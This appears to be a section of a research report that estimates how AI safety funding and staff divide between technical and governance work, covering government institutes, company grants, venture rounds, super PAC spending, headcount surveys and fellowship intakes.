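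## How do government, company and political money change the balance?

Lists of philanthropic grants leave out most of the money that governments, AI companies and political donors put into the field. Including government and company money would probably lower the governance share from the 2025 estimate of 48%, because most of that money pays for research and testing. Adding election spending by groups that want stricter AI rules would then raise the share by only a percentage point or two.

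### Public research money

The 2026 history of the field lists about $339 million from government bodies, most of it from 2023 to 2025. The table divides that money, in millions of dollars, between outside research and government institutes.

| Source | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI taskforce, now the AI Security Institute (AISI) | 125 | Institute |
| Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK research agency ARIA | 74 | Research |
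| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 | Institute |
| AISI's Alignment Project | 34 | Research |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) program on safe learning systems | 20 | Research |
| Australia's AI safety institute | 19.7 | Institute |
| US AI safety institute | 10 | Institute |
| GARD, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA | 10 | Research |
| EU AI Office | 9.8 | Institute |

The history gives a combined figure of $159 million for the UK taskforce and the Alignment Project. The split above assumes that this comprises £100 million for the taskforce and £27 million for the Alignment Project, at about $1.25 to the pound.

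The four research programs total about $138 million, and all are technical. ARIA's program, for example, looks for ways to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, while GARD worked on defenses against inputs designed to fool a model.

The Alignment Project has both public and private money. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropic funders among the project's backers, but found no published amount for any of them. The missing breakdown doesn't affect the governance share, because the money goes to technical research regardless of who gave it.

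The United States has since added AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF run with the government's AI testing center, CAISI. It pays university teams to work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance (evidence that a system is safe enough to use). Awards are about $1.5 million for one year, so ten would add about $15 million to technical research. A second round of applications closed in November 2026.

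### Institute budgets and institute grants

A government institute's running budget pays for its own staff, computers and offices, while its grants go to researchers elsewhere. Philanthropic totals count only grants. Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025, for instance, doesn't include its own payroll. Adding an institute's whole budget to these totals therefore makes public money look larger than it would if only its grants were counted.

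The AI Security Institute's grants to outsiders are fairly small. According to its *Grants* page, its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in any country. Even 100 grants at the maximum would cost £20 million, a fifth of the taskforce's original £100 million. Researchers get the money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, so the total awarded can be much higher than the total paid so far.

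An earlier AISI scheme chose 20 projects on "systemic" safety, meaning AI's effects on systems such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. One of its goals was to bring researchers, policymakers and companies together. Some of those projects could reasonably count as governance research, so even AISI's grants aren't purely technical.

### Is a government testing body technical or governance work?

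Five of the nine entries in the table are institutes, and they account for $201 million of the $339 million. Governance gets between 0% and 59% of the public money, depending on how much of the institutes' funding goes to governance work.

The institutes' work could be classed as either technical or governance. Much of it is testing AI models, which counts as technical when a nonprofit such as METR does it, but governments pay for the institutes' tests to help decide what to do about AI. AISI tells applicants that their research could inform both model testing and advice on AI policy.

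It is more consistent to count testing as technical work whether a nonprofit or a ministry does it. But institutes also advise ministers and negotiate with their counterparts abroad, and the EU AI Office helps enforce a law, all of which is governance work. A fair split would count most of the $201 million as technical and a meaningful minority as governance, though the budget totals don't show how large that minority should be.

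### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's grants fall between philanthropy and company money because its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. Counting them as company-linked lowers the expected 2026 philanthropic total in Manifund's bulletin from $1.85 billion to $1.60 billion.

By November 2026, Manifund could still find no list of recipients for the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" grants, worth more than $130 million. The foundation has been much more open about its other programs. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced over $125 million for scientific datasets and described several of the recipients. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named all 163 community nonprofits that would share another $50 million. Neither of these two programs funds AI safety, so their grants should not count toward the total.

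The resilience grants probably lean heavily toward technical work. The OpenAI Foundation says on its home page that the program supports "practical technical solutions" to AI's risks. It also hired Michael Belinsky, who had led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety research program, and has been recruiting a program officer for model safety.

However, the program covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety, so some of the $130 million may fall outside AI safety. If half went to technical safety research, that would be $65 million, about 40% of what Coefficient Giving's technical team gave in 2025.

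Recipients may have received little of this money so far. By late September the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures Manifund cites from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy.

### Other company money

The AI Safety Fund is much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies, set it up in October 2023. The fund gave $4.0 million in 2024 and $5.2 million in December 2025 for tests of biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities. It now appears to be winding down. By November 2026, it had announced no new grantees that year, and it plans to spend its remaining money on a few narrow research projects.

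NVIDIA made a far larger promise in October 2026, committing computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, Manifund reports. That is $50 million a year, more than five times what the AI Safety Fund gave in both of its rounds. But the gift isn't equivalent to $250 million in grants, because NVIDIA makes the chips and may spend much less than that, and because a laboratory can't pay salaries with computing time. Nearly all of it will support technical work, since policy researchers rarely need many chips.

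Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, set up a $5 million fund in September 2026. The fund's topics include interpretability, oversight and models that can tell when someone is testing them, all of which are technical. Part of the support is time with experts from Mercor's platform.

### Venture investment

The 2026 history lists five venture capital rounds for safety and security startups, worth $268.5 million in total:

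- Protect AI raised $108.5 million.
- HiddenLayer raised $50 million.
- Goodfire raised $50 million.
- Gray Swan raised $40 million.
- Lakera raised $20 million.

All five companies do technical work, so adding these rounds to the grant totals would sharply lower the governance share. The rounds are better counted separately, because investors expect a return and four of the five companies mainly sell security for AI systems. Securing a bank's chatbot, for example, may do nothing to reduce catastrophic risks. Only Goodfire, which works on interpretability and raised 19% of the money, is close to what philanthropic funders mean by technical safety research.

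The list is also incomplete. Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new organizations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, says its 30 nonprofits and companies have raised $500 million in further funding. That figure mixes grants with investment and covers three fields, so it can't simply replace the $268.5 million.

Governance work has no comparable market. A company may pay for a tool that blocks attacks on its model, but few customers will pay for advice on an international treaty. Venture money is therefore likely to widen the gap in favor of technical work while investors remain interested in AI security.

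### Safety work inside AI companies

AI companies also pay their own safety teams, but the totals at the end of this section exclude that spending. Including it would probably lower the governance share considerably. Assuming pay and computing cost $1 million per researcher, 200 researchers would cost more than Coefficient Giving's technical team gave away in 2025.

Deciding what to count is hard, though. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and is now a standard step in making a commercial chatbot. Announcements are also a poor guide. In July 2023 OpenAI promised one safety team 20% of its computing power over four years but disbanded the team the following May.

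### Lobbying by AI companies

AI companies have quickly increased their spending on US federal lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures reported by the Norwegian site digi.no in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The two companies spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter, more than half of their combined total for the half-year, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

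Larger technology companies still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The broadest count, from Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026), is $20 million spent by 11 technology companies and their trade associations from January to March.

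AI companies' lobbying spending doesn't belong in the governance share. Lobbying reports list the topics a company raised but not how much it spent on each, and these companies also lobby about data centers, antitrust and social media. When they lobby on AI safety rules, they often want to limit them.

Nonprofits that support stricter rules also lobby, but grant lists already include some of the money they spend, such as SFF's grant to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Adding the group's lobbying expenses to the total would count that money twice.

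### Election spending on AI rules

Election spending is much larger than OpenAI and Anthropic's spending on lobbying. Most of it comes from super PACs, US political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they work independently of the candidates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2025–26 election cycle.

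That total comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Her article *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million for AI and cryptocurrency groups together and $170 million for cryptocurrency groups, which leaves $80 million for AI groups. This matches the tracker's total, but it isn't independent confirmation because both figures come from White's work.

Two networks on opposite sides did most of the spending:

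- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic is a significant backer, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million.

PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* counts $36.0 million spent in support of lighter regulation, about a third more than the $26.8 million spent in support of stronger regulation. The totals come from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings through November 11, 2026.

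PaidForPolitics is a little-known site, and its figures for the two sides add up to $16 million less than White's total, partly because it covers fewer groups. In South Carolina's Senate race, it counts $2.3 million for the Republican Darline Graham. Sataua counts $4.8 million, including money from a super PAC that promotes data centers. Support for data centers isn't an argument about safety rules, so the narrower count is arguably more useful here.

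Public First's network spent about $15 million, or 56% of all pro-regulation spending, supporting Alex Bores in a June primary for a New York House seat. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

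Both networks became much more cautious afterward. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The $26.8 million is therefore a poor guide to what supporters of regulation will spend in a normal year.

### Money given and money spent

Some published figures for political money are much higher because they count donations rather than spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. That is more than twice what the super PACs spent on federal races.

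Part of the difference is unspent money. Stan reports that Leading the Future launched with around $100 million and finished the cycle with just over $20 million. Adding donations to spending would count much of the rest twice because, as White warns in *Tech Influence Watch*, donations, super PAC funds and election spending are the same money at different stages.

Transfers between groups can inflate the total in the same way. PaidForPolitics found that groups favoring lighter regulation had passed $47.0 million to other political committees, more than they spent on candidates. Much of that money probably went from Leading the Future to its own Democratic and Republican arms, which then did all of the network's direct spending.

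### Why grant databases miss political money

Databases of AI safety grants rely mainly on foundations' grant lists and charities' tax filings. US charities can't support candidates, so money for election campaigns has to go through other organizations, such as super PACs, which report their donors to the FEC. Many of the largest donors are individuals who don't have to publish a list of their other gifts.

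Some governance funding appears in neither foundation grant records nor election filings. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that it not use the money for elections. This isn't a foundation grant, and election filings wouldn't show how the nonprofit spent it. Since such nonprofits can generally keep their donors private, the public may learn about a gift like this only if the donor announces it.

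The FEC covers only federal elections, so its data also leave out state races, where AI super PACs on both sides have spent money (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). This omission could be important because states have passed much of the US legislation on advanced AI.

### How far the three flows move the share

The estimate below starts with the 2025 figures for Coefficient Giving's two teams and SFF's largest grants, which are $149.3 million for governance and $159.2 million for technical work. It then adds $113 million a year of public money ($46 million for research and $67 million for institutes), spread evenly over 2023 to 2025.

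The only company money included is the AI Safety Fund's $5.2 million. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants and NVIDIA's pledge date from 2026, and venture investment isn't comparable with grants. The result depends mostly on how one classifies the institutes:

institutes as technical: 149.3 / (149.3 + 159.2 + 113 + 5.2) = 149.3 / 426.7 ≈ 35%

institutes as governance: (149.3 + 67) / 426.7 = 216.3 / 426.7 ≈ 51%

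If testing counts as technical, the figure is closer to 35%. Spreading the budgets evenly over three years is a rough assumption, because some may last much longer. Spreading them over six years would narrow the range to 40–49%.

The only political money the estimate adds is the $26.8 million spent by supporters of stronger regulation, or $13.4 million a year over the two-year election cycle. It excludes Leading the Future's spending, which is also about AI policy, because the stated aim is lighter regulation rather than a lower risk of catastrophe. Subtracting that spending to measure the balance of political pressure would leave the supporters of regulation $9.2 million behind.

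Company money probably moved the balance further toward technical work in 2026, because the OpenAI Foundation's grants and NVIDIA's pledge are both much larger than the AI Safety Fund. The table uses 2025 amounts, in millions of dollars, because there is no reliable philanthropic split for 2026 to use as a starting point.

| Money included | Total | Governance share | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
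| Philanthropy only | 309 | 48% | – |
| Plus public and company money | 427 | 35–51% | Probably down |
| Plus political money for stronger rules | 440 | 37–52% | Slightly up |

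## How many people do each kind of work?

Probably between a third and a half of the people in AI safety work on governance. The most detailed count, from September 2025, lists about 600 people in technical work and 500 in governance, so 45% work in governance. The same author's 2022 figures put that share at 25%, but part of the increase since then comes from a longer list of organizations. The 2025 count also probably leaves out many technical staff at AI companies and universities.

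### The two counts

Both counts are the work of one researcher. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates 604 full-time equivalents (FTE) in 67 active technical organizations and 500 in 49 "non-technical" ones, which work on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 and 100. The shares are:

2022: 100 / (100 + 300) = 25%

2025: 500 / (500 + 604) ≈ 45%

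To make the 2025 count, McAleese searched for organizations online and with an AI research tool. He estimated each one's size from its staff page, its LinkedIn profile, what it had published and who had worked on those publications. He called the final number "an intuitive guess". If an organization also did other things, he guessed what fraction of its staff worked on AI safety.

The guesswork shows in his published table, which lists exactly 5 or 10 staff for 19 of the 45 governance organizations. His 2022 estimates had wide 95% confidence intervals of 99 to 558 people for technical work and 41 to 203 for the rest. The 2025 count has no intervals, but there is little reason to think it is much more precise.

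The published tables also differ slightly from the headline numbers. The governance table adds up to 489 people in 45 organizations, so it is missing four small organizations with 11 people in total. On the technical side, a reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced these with one row of 30, which lowered the active technical total from 620 to 604. The table now has 66 active organizations, so he seems not to have updated the headline number of organizations.

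His two categories don't quite match technical and governance work as defined here, because he has no separate category for field-building. The technical table includes 53 people at four field-building organizations: MATS (which pairs new researchers with mentors), Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety and PIBBSS. The governance table includes 15 people at Open Philanthropy, a funder. Leaving out these 68 people raises the governance share only from 45% to 47% (485 of 1,036), so field-building doesn't seriously distort the 2025 figure.

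### How much has the governance share really risen?

Taken at face value, the two counts imply that governance staff grew far faster than technical staff over the three years:

technical: (600 / 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 26% a year

governance: (500 / 100)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 71% a year

But McAleese reports growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for governance staff. These rates come from curves he fitted to estimates for every year from 2010 to 2025, a much longer period. The 30% figure is also odd because he fitted a straight line to the governance data. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls over time. One reader of his charts concluded that governance had grown more slowly than technical work in the last three years.

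The gap exists mainly because McAleese gave each organization its 2025 size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, was founded in 2010 and has 30 technical safety staff in the table, so the model includes 30 people there in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI that year, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and cited DeepMind as an example.

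Overstating early headcounts makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese's older model assumed that an organization starts with about one person and grows steadily to its present size. He acknowledged that this assumption is probably more realistic, but said it would be wrong for organizations that grow quickly and then level off.

The other reason is that he listed many more organizations in 2025. Thirteen of the governance organizations he added already existed in 2022, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society. Together they had 128 people in 2025, more than his entire governance estimate for 2022. The 71% growth rate therefore includes some people who were already doing the same work in 2022.

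Two other comparisons help separate real growth from the effect of listing more organizations. One includes only the 33 organizations that McAleese named in 2022 and counts any that closed or dropped off the list as zero. The other calculates the 2022 totals from the 2025 tables, using founding and closing dates as his model does.

| Comparison | Technical, 2022 | Governance, 2022 | Governance share, 2022 | Technical, 2025 | Governance, 2025 | Governance share, 2025 |
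|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | 300 | 100 | 25% | 600 | 500 | 45% |
| Organizations named in 2022 | 197 | 76 | 28% | 223 | 166 | 43% |
| 2025 tables, backdated | 386 | 294 | 43% | 604 | 489 | 45% |

Backdating almost removes the increase, but this comparison is biased against finding one because it gives any organization that grew after 2022 its later size in both years. The governance organizations seem to have grown more. The 12 that McAleese named in 2022 more than doubled in total size, and half of that increase came from GovAI (10 to 40 people) and Epoch AI (4 to 20). The 21 technical groups grew by 13% in total, partly because three of them closed or stopped doing technical work.

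Following the same organizations over time is better, though an estimate can change even when the staff doesn't. The estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, rose from 4 to 25 people, while the estimate for CHAI, a Berkeley center, fell from 25 to 10. Both changes look more like different judgments about whom to count than changes in staff. Without these two organizations, the governance share still rises, from 30% to 40%.

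A rough correction to the headline figures gives a similar starting point. Suppose that the organizations missing from the 2022 list were, on average, half their 2025 size at the time. That adds 64 people to governance and 72 to technical work, and the unrounded 2022 totals were 86 and 277:

governance share in 2022 = (86 + 64) / (86 + 64 + 277 + 72) = 150 / 499 ≈ 30%

This may count some technical people twice, because McAleese's 2022 figures included a row for researchers who didn't belong to any listed organization. Even so, governance's share of staff very likely rose between 2022 and 2025, by about 10 to 15 percentage points rather than 20.

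### Safety staff at the AI companies

The criticism that matters most for the 2025 share concerns McAleese's figures for technical safety staff at the large AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Readers were surprised by how low these numbers were, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

McAleese said he worked from the companies' research agendas and publications and counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that his count could be too low because the companies had been growing fast. He also said that a company may have many employees who work on safety part of the time. An FTE count should in principle include them, but outsiders can't see how they divide their time.

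The four companies have 90 technical safety staff in his table. Doubling that number gives:

governance share = 500 / (500 + 604 + 90) = 500 / 1,194 ≈ 42%

An error of that size would lower the share by about three percentage points. Companies also employ people to work on governance. The table lists 10 each at OpenAI and DeepMind but has no row for Anthropic. Doubling those 20 as well gives a share of 43%.

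The true number could be much more than double. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where McAleese counts 25 people in technical and governance work combined.

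One number can't simply replace the other. Mentat warns that the column doesn't define "safety", which can cover alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and the trust-and-safety teams that deal with product abuse. Much trust-and-safety work has little to do with catastrophic risk. Olson also counted about six months later, at companies that were hiring quickly.

Still, her figure is useful as a high estimate. McAleese has 85 technical and 20 governance staff at the same companies, with nobody at xAI. If all 373 of Olson's people do technical work and his governance figures stay as they are, the share is:

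500 / (500 + 604 − 85 + 373) = 500 / 1,392 ≈ 36%

If the 373 divide between technical and governance work in the same proportions as McAleese's 105, governance's share is 40%. For that share to return to its 2022 level of 25%, the four companies in his table would need about 986 technical safety staff, eleven times his estimate.

Whether to include company staff depends on the purpose. A philanthropist choosing where to give may care mostly about people who need outside funding, and AI companies pay for their own teams. Without company staff, McAleese's figures give 480 people in governance and 514 in technical work, which puts governance at 48%. Governance's estimated share of philanthropic money in 2025 was also 48%, but the match shouldn't carry much weight, since governments and universities employ many of the remaining people.

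### Government institutes

Government bodies are among the largest entries in both tables. McAleese estimates 50 technical and 25 governance staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 governance staff at the European AI Office, and 10 at the US government's testing center, CAISI. He used the same method as for his other estimates, so these numbers could easily be wrong by a large factor.

Errors in these headcounts would change the governance share by only a few percentage points. Doubling both the technical and governance staff of the UK institute leaves the share at about 45%, because its staff divide two to one and the field as a whole is not far from even. The European office has a larger effect because all of its staff count as governance. If 100 of them worked on catastrophic risks, the share would be 48%, and if only 10 did, it would be 43%.

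### Academics and independent researchers

A researcher at CHAI objected that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organizations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. Many academics do relevant research without calling it AI safety or belonging to a group that does. The researcher also said that the count left out several Chinese groups and that CHAI had about 18 technical FTE, not 10.

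McAleese agreed with the main point. He said his count would entirely leave out, for example, someone who spends part of the week testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and part working on new alignment methods. He considered adding an "other" category to make up for this.

His 2022 count did have such a category, with 80 technical people, such as independent researchers and graduate students, and 10 people in governance. The 2025 tables include a few named individuals but no comparable category. Adding the same 80 and 10 to the 2025 totals would put the governance share at 43%, though the number of independent researchers may have grown since 2022.

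University groups account for roughly 130 of the 604 technical staff. If McAleese undercounted every university group as badly as CHAI says he undercounted its staff, the technical total would rise by about 105 and the governance share would fall to 41%. However, one group is weak evidence for correcting the counts of all the others. The adjusted total also excludes academics whose groups aren't on the list.

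Some governance estimates are probably too high. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre said that the 25 people listed there work on a broad range of AI ethics, governance and humanities topics, perhaps a quarter of which would be relevant to the governance of transformative AI. They expected the same to be roughly true of other broad institutes, such as Ada Lovelace. Counting only a quarter of the staff at these two institutes would remove 30 people from the governance total and lower governance's share to 44%. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated in such cases.

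Academics are missing from the governance count too. Another reader pointed to the large social science literature on AI governance, and few of its authors work at the listed organizations. Deciding whom to include would be harder than for technical researchers, because a law professor who writes about AI liability may be doing work that a governance funder would pay for, or may be writing about car accidents involving AI.

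### Do upward revisions mean the count is still too low?

McAleese's later count raised his estimates for earlier years. In 2022 he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he estimated that there were more than 100. One reader noticed the change and argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing others now, and the true number could be 50–100% higher.

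McAleese replied that he had added organizations and switched to the model that gives every organization its full size from the start. The second change weakens the reader's argument because it inflates the estimates for past years and isn't evidence about the present count. DeepMind alone accounts for 30 of the people in the new figure for 2016. The added organizations do support the argument, because a list that was incomplete in 2022 may well be incomplete again.

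The effect on the governance share depends on who is missing. If both totals are too low by the same proportion, the share stays at 45%. If only the technical total is too low, the share falls to 36% if the true technical number is 50% higher, and to 29% if it is double. Given the doubts about companies and universities, it is reasonable to correct the technical total by more, but the governance total may also be missing many people.

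### Other estimates of the size of the field

The closest thing to an independent check on the 2022 split comes from 80,000 Hours. In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Benjamin Hilton, 2023) raised the organization's estimate from 300 to 400 FTE. The version posted as *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* gives a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It puts about three quarters of the people in technical research and the rest in strategy research, other governance research and advocacy.

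The 80,000 Hours estimate has the same total and the same 25% governance share as McAleese's count from a few months earlier. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because both drew on a small field where estimates circulate widely. 80,000 Hours also estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, but it was highly uncertain about that number and didn't divide it between technical and governance work.

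More recent estimates are much higher. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites a 2025 total of 1,100 people, which it says may be an undercount because it includes only organizations that explicitly present themselves as working on AI safety. Its own estimate is "a few thousand" people focused on the most important risks from advanced AI. Co-founder Benjamin Todd is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone. According to Todd, 80,000 Hours also commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record), but they haven't been published.

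None of these larger totals comes with a split. If the field had 3,000 people, McAleese would have found little more than a third of them, and the governance share would depend mainly on the other 1,900. If three quarters of those did technical work, which seems plausible for people at AI companies and universities, the share would be about 33%:

(500 + 475) / 3,000 ≈ 33%

If they divided evenly, it would be 48%. A much more accurate total would therefore not show the split between technical and governance work unless someone also classified the people counted.

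The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third annual survey of technical research directions, and it gives rough staff numbers for many of them. But the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they aren't specialists in most of the topics. Their ranges can be very wide, such as 10 to 100 people for research on monitoring a model's written reasoning. Adding up the ranges wouldn't give a reliable total, because one person may work on several topics.

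McAleese also counted the researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles. He found 45 in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, an increase of about 88% a year. This count doesn't depend on his list of organizations, and it is consistent with rapid growth in governance research.

However, researchers choose these labels themselves. Someone who had studied data protection for ten years might have added "AI governance" after ChatGPT made the topic popular. The label also covers work on privacy, bias and corporate compliance that has little to do with catastrophic risk, and it misses campaigners and officials who don't publish academic work. In 2022, only about 8 of the 45 people with the label worked outside the organizations whose staff McAleese had already counted. He hasn't published the same comparison for 2025, or a matching count for any technical label, so the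 profiles can't be used to calculate the share of people who work on governance.

### What has happened since September 2025?

No one has published a new count of both kinds of work in 2026. In May 2026, Marcus Abramovitch used a figure of about 1,400 people in his argument about grantmakers' workload. That figure is an extrapolation from McAleese's two totals, which grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or 40% a year. Eight more months at that rate gives about 1,380.

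In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who called 1,400 too low said McAleese had undercounted staff at AI companies and left out academics doing relevant work. Both omissions would tend to make the technical total too low. The grantmaker also found McAleese's model "weird" and didn't trust estimates based on it, but had no newer number to offer. The objection is still useful evidence, because someone who reviews grants across the field sees many projects that don't show up in a web search.

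Separate projections for the two kinds of work depend heavily on the growth rates used. At the headline rates of 26% for technical work and 71% for governance, governance would have overtaken technical work by May 2026, with about 715 people to 700. At McAleese's fitted rates of 21% and 30%, technical work would still be ahead, with about 680 people to 600. The first projection mistakenly treats organizations that were missing from the 2022 list as new growth, so these two counts are not enough to show that governance now has more staff than technical work.

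## Which kind of work do training programmes and job openings lead to?

People entering the field divide between technical and governance work in roughly the same proportions as those already in it. Training programmes with usable figures suggest a governance share of 45–49% for 2025, compared with 45% in McAleese's count of existing staff. But the training estimate leaves out more technical programmes than governance ones, so newcomers may lean slightly more toward technical work.

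### How large are the programs?

MATS, a 12-week mentoring programme, takes mostly technical people. On the governance side, GovAI runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology experts in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also has a policy fellowship.

| Program | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
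|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | no figure | 77 (winter 2024–25) and 98 (summer) | 108 (summer only) |
| GovAI fellowships | 36 in 2024 | 81 | about 100 (planned) |
| Horizon Fellowship | over 80 in total from 2022 to 2025 | included in the total | 35 |
| IAPS fellowship | no figure | 29 | no figure |

Most of these numbers come from the programmes themselves. MATS reported the 77 scholars for winter 2024–25, and its *Stream–applicant matching* records 108 people who accepted a place in summer 2026. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its 2025 intake as 81, up 125%, which implies 36 the year before, though the director's introduction gives 74 for 2025. The Horizon figures are from a job notice published in early 2026, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Longterm Wiki is a second-hand source for two figures, the 98 for MATS in summer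 2025 (from *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program*) and the 29 for IAPS.

GovAI's fellowship should be almost three times as large in 2026 as it was in 2024. MATS's cohorts grew by 40% between winter 2024–25 and summer 2026, but that understates its growth, because it planned a second cohort for autumn 2026.

Governance places seem much harder to get. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, or 222 for each fellow, while MATS had about 17 applicants for each offer in summer 2026. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, since one person can apply to several GovAI cohorts in a year and some application forms take longer than others. Still, a lack of interest clearly doesn't limit the number of governance trainees.

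### How MATS divides its places

MATS trains people for both kinds of work, but governance is a small part of the program. In winter 2024–25, governance researchers were 17% of the people who applied to be mentors and 16% of those MATS accepted. Only 8 of the 77 scholars (10%) worked under governance mentors, who had 1.3 scholars each on average, compared with 2.2 for technical mentors.

The share may have risen since. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Applicants could choose several tracks. Of those who got offers, 17 had chosen policy and strategy, and 20 had chosen technical governance. Governance therefore accounted for at most 37 of the offers (29%), assuming nobody got an offer in a track they hadn't chosen. The real number is probably lower, because some people will have chosen both governance tracks, or chosen one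 and then joined a technical project.

At MATS, about 45% of policy applicants reached the final stage, compared with 38% of applicants for the empirical track, which covers experimental technical research. But mentors then ranked only 15% of the policy finalists, compared with 23% of the empirical ones. Governance may have had fewer places per finalist. The two groups of finalists may also not have been equally strong, because MATS had screened the empirical applicants with a separate scoring formula.

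If taking an online course counted as entering the field, BlueDot Impact's participants would far outnumber the people counted above. According to Longterm Wiki, BlueDot has trained over 7,000 people since 2022, but the wiki doesn't give separate figures for technical and governance courses. Finishing an online course is also a much smaller step than doing three months of full-time research.

### The 2025 intake compared with existing staff

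Suppose MATS gave governance the same 10% of its places in summer 2025 as in the previous winter. Its two cohorts then contribute 157 technical trainees and 18 in governance. GovAI and IAPS add 110 governance fellows:

governance share of 2025 intake = (18 + 110) / (18 + 110 + 157) = 128 / 285 ≈ 45%

Horizon placed about 20 fellows a year before 2026. Adding 20 raises the share to 49%.

The estimate omits several technical programs: ARENA (an engineering course for aspiring safety researchers), LASR Labs, the Astra Fellowship and Anthropic's fellowship for people changing career. The main governance omission is the Talos Network, which focuses on finding jobs for its fellows. Adding 100 technical trainees would lower the governance share from 49% to 37%, so the omissions affect the result more than anything in the calculation.

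*Where do AI safety fellows go?* shows a similar split among 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, found through LinkedIn. GovAI, Talos and IAPS account for 192 of them, and the mainly technical programmes MATS, Apart and PIBBSS for 301, which gives a governance share of 39%. The share rises to 43% if a tenth of the MATS alumni did governance work. These figures leave out ERA and Pivotal, which train people for both kinds of work, and Tarbell, which trains journalists. The collection doesn't cover Horizon, ARENA, LASR Labs or Anthropic's fellowship.

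The evidence fits an intake with about the same share of people in technical work as the existing workforce, or a slightly higher one. It doesn't suggest that governance trainees are about to change the balance of the field. Governance training has been growing quickly, though, so a full count for 2026 could look different.

### Where graduates go

Most programmes report that a large majority of their graduates stay in the field, but they track only some graduates and define "the field" differently.

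| Group | Date | People traced | Result | Not traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four cohorts | 2024 | 72 | 78% in alignment work | about 85 |
| MATS, all cohorts | Autumn 2025 or shortly before | 123 | see below | about 320 |
| Nine fellowships | probably 2025 | 647 | about 80% in AI safety | about 650–1,300 |
| GovAI | 2025 annual report | no figure | about 60% in longer-term governance jobs after a year | no figure |
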